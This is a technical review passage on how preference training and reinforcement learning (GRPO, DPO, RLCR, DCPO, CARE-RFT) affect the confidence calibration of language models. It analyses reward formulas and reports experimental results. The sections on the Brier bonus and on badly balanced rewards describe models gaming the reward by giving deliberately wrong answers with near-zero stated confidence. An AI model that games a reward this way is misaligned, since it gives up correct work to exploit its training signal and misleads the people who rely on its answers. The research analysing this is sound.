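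Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, but it could take a very long time among equally rewarded answers. When 95% of the policy's answers are correct, the advantage has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, which slows the drift. Their claim that the equation holds regardless of KL regularisation is also too strong, because a KL penalty changes the objective and gives it a unique optimum.

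In a grid-world test with several equally good destinations, a policy trained with GRPO put most of its probability on just one. A similar drift toward one option may help explain why models in an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues settled on one number when asked to choose randomly between 1 and 2.

So the objective rewards equally good outputs equally, but it favours confidence on questions the policy can't resolve. As in the earlier two-answer example, a policy that samples its answers gets the most reward by always giving the likelier one. Without a KL penalty, a model that was calibrated at 70% would therefore move towards complete certainty and an ECE of 0.30 until training ended. In theory this is a strong push towards overconfidence, but Sinha and colleagues measured coverage of good outcomes, not calibration.

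### DPO on one-sided preferences

Let Δ be how much DPO has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. The loss for one comparison is

−log(1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)))

If people choose response A over response B in 75% of repeated comparisons, the average loss is lowest at βΔ = log 3, or about 1.10. If they choose A every time, the loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so no finite Δ minimizes it for any β. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so every pair looks as if people always chose the same response.

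According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and colleagues argued in 2023 that fitting a separate reward model also regularises the training, and that DPO loses this benefit, so the policy may become deterministic. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) gives the same diagnosis, that one-sided preferences leave the Bradley-Terry reward undefined and DPO in effect ignores the KL penalty.

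Azar and colleagues' alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the DPO loss with (Δ − 1/(2β))², which gives Δ a finite target for every pair (5 when β = 0.1). Reaching that target can still leave the model miscalibrated. If the two responses differ only in their answers and the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 70%, raising its log-odds by 5 takes it to 99.7%.

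The experimental evidence comes mostly from small problems. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, reports a synthetic test in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. On the arithmetic-style puzzles of *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), DPO needed a larger β to stay stable, and even with the best β it did no better than the SFT model on puzzles unlike those in training. That experiment measured accuracy, so it shows overfitting but not overconfidence.

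Real runs have some protection against runaway margins, because all the pairs share the same weights and developers usually stop after a few passes. The Zephyr training log discussed earlier shows no runaway margins on held-out pairs, though the margins on the training pairs could still have been too large.

### Is preference collapse a training failure?

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* defines "preference collapse" as a property of the exact optimum, so it would occur even if the reward model captured people's preferences perfectly and training reached that optimum.

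Under the tilt formula, a nearly even preference can become extreme. Suppose people choose A over B 51% of the time and the reference model gives them equal probability. The tilted policy gives A a probability of 51% with β = 1, 60% with β = 0.1 and 98% with β = 0.01.

The paper focuses on β = 1, where the bias comes from the reference model. The policy's odds between two responses are then the reference odds multiplied by the odds of people's preferences. In tests on Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually gave one of two sampled responses nearly all of their combined probability, so people's preferences could hardly change the outcome. This imbalance may arise because longer texts have much lower probabilities.

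*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, by an overlapping group of researchers, links this idea to calibration. It argues that preference training makes a model favour one of two responses more strongly than people do, and that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model favours one letter whether or not it is right. The four aligned models it tested had ECEs of 0.142 to 0.201 (quoted earlier) on a mix of three question sets, and 0.085 to 0.133 on a fourth, ARC-Challenge.

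The miscalibration is real, but the experiments don't show that preference collapse caused it. None of them varied the amount of collapse while holding the rest of the training fixed. The researchers also chose these models partly because they were poorly calibrated, and note that the official Llama-3.1-8B did reasonably well in their tests. They class Vicuna-7B as an RLHF model, but its developers used no reward training, so its ECE of 0.142 can't come from collapse caused by RLHF.

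### Stopping early

Developers can stop training before the policy reaches its optimum. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* notes that OpenAI appears to have done this, and argues that stopping early can reduce the bias of RLHF but not remove it, because the target itself is biased.

Stopping training before it reaches the tilted distribution could have a large effect on confidence when β is small. Suppose the reference model has 70% confidence in an answer, the reward for each answer is the reference model's own log-probability, and β = 0.1. The tilted confidence is then 99.99%. If training covers only a tenth of the distance in log-odds, the confidence is 84%, which is still overconfident but far less so than the formula predicts.

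If training moves the policy directly from the reference model toward the tilted distribution, stopping early can't cause overconfidence that the tilt wouldn't have caused anyway. But training doesn't always take a direct route. Dymetman's larger model collapsed before it got near its target, and stopping partway through such a run could leave a policy more concentrated than the tilted distribution.

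A useful experiment would measure calibration at regular intervals during one RLHF run. Zhu and colleagues' PPO run comes close, but it used LoRA, which may have limited how far the policy moved.

### Which departures are shown to damage calibration?

Preference collapse isn't in the table because it belongs to the tilt itself.

| Departure from the target | Expected effect on confidence | What the experiments measured |
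|---|---|---|
| GRPO's division, yes-or-no forecasts | Up, to the extremes | Calibration, which became much worse |
| GRPO's division, several outcomes | Up or down | Forecast scores and concentration |
| Network can't represent the target | Up on questions it can't resolve | Diversity |
| No KL penalty | Up on questions it can't resolve | Diversity |
| DPO on one-sided pairs | Up | Overfitting and accuracy |
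| Early stopping | Usually down, compared with the tilt | No direct test of calibration |

Only the first row is based on experiments that changed one part of the training and measured calibration. Those experiments trained stated probabilities against random outcomes, so they can't show how much the algorithm contributes to the overconfidence in answer probabilities after preference training.

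## Does changing the training signal restore calibration?

If a flawed reward causes overconfidence, training with a better reward and the same optimiser should reduce it. However, a successful fix doesn't by itself show what caused the problem. Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence in image classifiers trained without a reward, and a reward for accurate confidence might also correct overconfidence that came from SFT.

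### What the tilt formula predicts for a Brier reward

The Brier score of a stated confidence s is (s − 1)² if the answer is right and s² if it is wrong. Because lower scores are better, the reward is the score with a minus sign. Suppose the model has written an answer that, as far as it can tell, has probability p of being right. The expected reward for stating s is then

−p(1 − s)² − (1 − p)s² = −p(1 − p) − (s − p)²

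The first term on the right doesn't depend on s, so it cancels when the probabilities are renormalised. That leaves

π\*(s) ∝ π₀(s) · exp(−(s − p)²/β)

where π₀(s) is the reference model's probability of stating s after that answer. The exponential is a bell curve centred on p, with a standard deviation of √(β/2). This is 0.22 for β = 0.1 and 0.07 for β = 0.01.

For example, take answers that are right 70% of the time, and a reference model that usually states 95%:

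| Stated confidence | Reference model | Tilted, β = 0.1 | Tilted, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 9% | 16% | 98% |
| 95% | 90% | 83% | 2% |
| Average | 92% | 91% | 70% |

With β = 0.1, the Brier reward hardly changes the confidence the model states. In the earlier example, which rewarded correctness exactly, the same β raised an answer probability from 70% to 99.2%. The Brier reward has a weaker effect because stating 95% instead of 70% lowers the expected reward by only 0.25², or 0.0625. A smaller β makes the correction nearly complete, but only if the reference model sometimes states 70%, because the tilt can't produce a statement that the reference model never makes.

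### Adding a Brier score to the correctness reward

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If the model states confidence s, a right answer receives a reward of 1 − (1 − s)² and a wrong one receives −s². They prove that, for any answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when s = p. They also prove that, among answers with calibrated confidence, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right. This is because stating p gives an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p.

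The bonus of 1 for a right answer is necessary. Without it, a calibrated statement earns −p(1 − p), so a model could get the highest possible reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from the idea of penalising wrong guesses. Kalai and colleagues' grading scheme sets a confidence threshold t and, after rescaling, gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. If the model counts as answering whenever s is above t, the average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is s − s²/2 for a right answer and −s²/2 for a wrong one, exactly half the RLCR reward.

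Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO and no KL penalty. One set of runs used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers removed. Another set used mathematics problems. These are the ECEs of stated confidence, with accuracy in brackets:

| Training and test questions | Base | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | 0.53 (40%) | 0.37 (63%) | 0.03 (62%) |
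| HotpotQA, six other sets | 0.40 (53%) | 0.46 (54%) | 0.21 (56%) |
| Mathematics, same task | 0.39 (56%) | 0.26 (73%) | 0.10 (73%) |
| Mathematics, five other sets | 0.45 (48%) | 0.49 (53%) | 0.25 (51%) |

The base model's stated confidence was already badly calibrated, and RLCR improved calibration by much more than RLVR had worsened it, so RLCR's success doesn't show that a correctness reward caused the original miscalibration. On the other question sets, where accuracy changed little, RLVR did make calibration worse.

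Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from the reward, not from its instruction to reason about uncertainty before stating a confidence. When Damani and colleagues gave the RLVR model the same instruction, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without that reasoning still had an ECE of 0.09.

These runs show that a model can learn to state p when the reward is highest at p. They don't test the bell curve, because they had no KL penalty.

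The Brier term may not improve the calibration of answer probabilities. If one of two possible answers is correct with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, their expected rewards under calibrated stated confidence are p² and (1 − p)². The difference is 2p − 1, the same as with a reward for correctness alone, so the incentive to sharpen the answer distribution is unchanged. An RLCR model could output a confidence of 70% and still give the same answer in nearly every sample. Damani and colleagues report an ECE based on answer probabilities only for the RLVR model, where it was 0.36 on HotpotQA.

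### How much does the choice of score matter?

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares a range of rewards for stated confidence. It defines a miscalibration penalty as the expected reward a model loses by stating confidence s when its answer is right with probability p. For RLCR's reward, the penalty is (s − p)².

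Models trained with a reward that depends only on correctness were the most overconfident in most of the tests. Yet the penalty for this reward is zero whatever confidence the model states, so by the paper's definition it is biased towards neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. The tilt formula also predicts that this reward will not change the confidence stated after a given answer.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, along with the penalty for stating 95% when 70% is right, calculated from the paper's formulas:

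| Reward | Penalty | Stated confidence after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | Most overconfident |
| "Overconfidence-1000" | 0.006 | Slightly less overconfident |
| Correctness plus Brier score (RLCR) | 0.063 | Well calibrated |
| "Brier-log hybrid" | 0.288 | Well calibrated |

Tan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the shape of the rewards. "Overconfidence-1000" penalises overconfidence less than an equal amount of underconfidence, and the hybrid does the opposite. But the strength of the penalty could also explain much of the pattern. If the starting model is overconfident, a weak penalty leaves it closer to where it began. For this error, "Overconfidence-1000" has about the same effect as RLCR's reward with a β ten times as large. With the correctness reward, the overconfidence may be left over from the starting model.

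Badly balanced rewards also taught models to give wrong answers. If the Brier term counts double, an answer with probability p of being correct, stated with confidence p, earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. A wrong answer with a stated confidence near 0 earns about 0, which is more, and it also counts as well calibrated. On the hardest third of the modified HotpotQA questions, accuracy was 9.6% with this reward, compared with 21.0% with the correctness reward and 20.3% with RLCR's. On a harder mathematics set, accuracy with the doubled Brier term fell to almost zero.

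### Starting models that state only a few values

According to the tilt formula, the reference model's tendencies should affect the result even when the reward is correct. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines such tendencies in Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the models' responses to mathematics problems stated a confidence below 0.5, and even wrong answers usually came with high stated confidence.

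They then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and two related methods. During training, ECE fell from 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The eight responses sampled for each question contained fewer than 5.3 different confidence values on average. The models apparently matched their average confidence to their average accuracy by moving among a few familiar values, without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

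Wang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the training updates. The gradient that makes a confidence value more likely is proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose a model is right half the time, and states 95% confidence in 99% of its responses and 50% in the other 1%. The average reward for stating 50% is 0.20 higher, but the gradient towards it is only 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.20 ≈ 0.002. If the model stated both values equally often, the gradient would be 0.05, so learning starts about 25 times more slowly when 50% is rare.

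This is a different mechanism from reward tilting. The training objective in the paper has no KL penalty, so the optimal policy outputs the available value closest to p, however rarely the starting model outputs it. The starting model still influences the result because training doesn't reach that optimum. With a KL penalty, the reference model would also influence the optimum itself.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of SFT before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and replaces the confidence stated in each with the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score (1 if correct, 0 if incorrect). The training set has 34,900 examples, with an equal number for each confidence value. The model learns the confidence values from every example but the reasoning only from correct responses.

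Starting reinforcement learning from CalibSFT lowered average ECE for all five methods tested. For RLCR, it fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general reasoning, which wasn't part of the training. RLCR's AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863 on mathematics and from 0.694 to 0.713 on general reasoning.

The improvement fits the prediction that the starting distribution matters, but CalibSFT both widens the range of stated values and teaches the model when to use them. Without reinforcement learning, it already had an ECE of 0.142 on mathematics, about the same as RLCR alone. A cleaner test would first train a model to state a wide range of values at random, then apply the same Brier reward.

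### Separating the rewards for accuracy and confidence

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B during GRPO training with a correctness reward. The model's average token-based confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49% to 60% and ECE improved from 0.311 to 0.248, but AUROC worsened from 0.796 to 0.749. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that RLVR severely damages calibration.

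The paper's main evidence for growing overconfidence is that "positive calibration error" rose from 0.312 to 0.362 after GRPO. The paper defines this as the part of ECE from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, so it should never be larger than ECE, but ECE after GRPO was 0.248. The researchers may have averaged over only the answers in those bins. If so, answers in overconfident bins became more overconfident, while the error over all answers shrank.

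Stated confidence also rose under correctness rewards. These are rough averages, estimated as before by adding ECE to accuracy:

| Study | Test questions | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | 93% | 100% |
| Ma and colleagues | Mathematics | 90% | 95% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | 94% | 96% |

The reward doesn't depend on the stated number, so tilting can't raise the confidence that follows a given text. Training could have changed the reasoning that comes before the number, for example by making it sound more certain, or updates meant for the reasoning could have altered the confidence as well, because both use the same weights. These experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

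In RLCR, one reward covers the whole response, so a well-chosen confidence can reinforce poor reasoning. Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and a calibration reward only to the stated confidence. Average ECE was 0.128 with this separation, compared with 0.258 without it, and accuracy was 60.8%, compared with 57.3%.

They also prove that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model. The proof assumes that confident responses are right more often. A model can lower its average confidence by giving confident responses less often, but this also makes right answers rarer. The conflict affects how training reaches the optimum, since RLCR's theorem shows that the optimum itself can be both accurate and calibrated.

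It is less clear how much RLCR reduces accuracy in practice. Ma and colleagues report 56.5% accuracy for RLCR and 60.4% for GRPO, but the GRPO model scored 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence. Most of the difference may therefore come from the prompt. In Damani and colleagues' tests on the training tasks, RLCR reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

DCPO's calibration reward isn't a proper scoring rule, as Tan and colleagues also point out. It penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence s and a target that combines the response's correctness with its group's success rate. If the two are weighted equally and 70% of a group's responses are right, the target is 0.85 for right responses and 0.35 for wrong ones. A model that can't distinguish right from wrong responses does best by always stating the median target, 0.85, which is 15 percentage points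 too high. Even with this miscalibrated optimum, DCPO can still improve a model whose stated confidence starts with an ECE of 0.435.

The appropriate target depends on when the model states its confidence. Before reasoning, it can only estimate how often its attempts at the question succeed, but afterwards it can judge the answer it wrote. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence at both points. The target for the earlier estimate was the success rate across a group of attempts, and the target for the later one was whether the individual response was correct. On a mathematics test, their 7-billion-parameter model's ECE was 52.5% lower than that of the best method that states confidence only once.

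### Keeping the model close to its reference

Another approach keeps the reward and changes the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, first measured the effect of the ordinary KL penalty by training Qwen2.5-3B using GRPO with and without it. They estimated the model's confidence from ten sampled responses per question. Without the penalty, ECE rose by 0.108 over the base model. With the penalty, ECE rose by only 0.023, but accuracy on a mathematics benchmark was 51% instead of 61%.

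This fits the tilt formula, in which a stronger penalty means a larger β and less sharpening. It also fits any other account in which calibration worsens as the model moves away from its starting point. The kind of update also mattered. Training only on responses with above-average rewards made the model overconfident, while training only on those with below-average rewards raised ECE by making it unsure even of right answers.

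CARE-RFT tries to keep the benefit of the penalty without the loss of accuracy. In the ordinary KL penalty, log(π/π₀) grows without limit when the policy favours something the reference model considers very unlikely. CARE-RFT replaces π₀ in the denominator with a mixture of the policy and the reference model:

log(π / (απ + (1 − α)π₀))

This can't exceed log(1/α), which is 0.22 for α = 0.8. Li and colleagues tested the method with three reinforcement learning algorithms and report that it matched the reasoning performance of training without a penalty and recovered the base model's calibration.

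The change of penalty alone doesn't predict that result. The earlier example had a correctness reward, a 70% confident reference model and a policy that can't learn the answers. With exp(1/β) = 3, the optimal policy is 78% confident under the ordinary KL penalty. It is 96% confident under the new penalty with α = 0.8, because the policy is penalized little for moving far from the reference model. At the same β, CARE-RFT should therefore allow more overconfidence in its final answers. Calibration may have survived because of a different choice of β, limited training time, or the way the penalty acts on individual tokens in long responses.

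### Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning

The starting model in *Know When You're Wrong* had already been through reinforcement learning, so the paper's comparison of SFT, GRPO and DPO also tests whether SFT can restore calibration. SFT lowered that model's average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879.

The paper states that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but its figures support this only for DPO's AUROC, which fell to 0.785. GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.809. ECE improved with both methods, falling to 0.135 with GRPO and 0.117 with DPO, which the paper attributes to higher accuracy.

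More detailed results from TriviaQA give better evidence about the cause. The model answered each question and then judged whether its answer was correct. Its confidence was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". SFT trained it on the correct verdicts with cross-entropy. GRPO gave a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one, with a KL coefficient of 0.001.

A calibrated probability of "Yes" minimises expected cross-entropy. With the 1-or-0 reward and β = 0.001, the tilt formula instead predicts that the model will switch from near-certain "No" to near-certain "Yes" as the answer's estimated chance of being right passes 50%. If an answer looks 44% likely to be right, the expected reward for "No" is 0.12 higher than for "Yes". Dividing this by β shifts the log-odds by 120 towards "No", so the model should almost always say "No".

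The paper sorts the answers into ten equal groups by confidence. The middle groups show the following accuracy and average confidence:

| Group | Starting model | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24%, 0.23 | 15%, 0.23 | 17%, 0.00 | 18%, 0.00 |
| 4 | 34%, 0.98 | 23%, 0.31 | 30%, 0.00 | 27%, 0.00 |
| 5 | 45%, 1.00 | 44%, 0.46 | 44%, 0.01 | 42%, 0.29 |
| 6 | 59%, 1.00 | 64%, 0.64 | 67%, 0.96 | 62%, 1.00 |
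| 7 | 74%, 1.00 | 81%, 0.78 | 79%, 1.00 | 88%, 1.00 |

After SFT, confidence follows accuracy fairly closely. After GRPO, confidence jumps from 0.01 in the group that is right 44% of the time to 0.96 in the group that is right 67% of the time, as the calculation predicts. The starting model was already nearly certain of answers that were right only 34% of the time, so GRPO moved the jump close to the point that maximises reward.

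The match supports the claim that a 1-or-0 reward produces overconfidence even when it measures correctness perfectly. It can't confirm the exact exponential form, because maximising reward without a KL penalty predicts the same jump. The success of SFT also doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the starting model's miscalibration, because the SFT data included correctness labels for the tested tasks, and training on such labels could calibrate a model whatever had made it overconfident.
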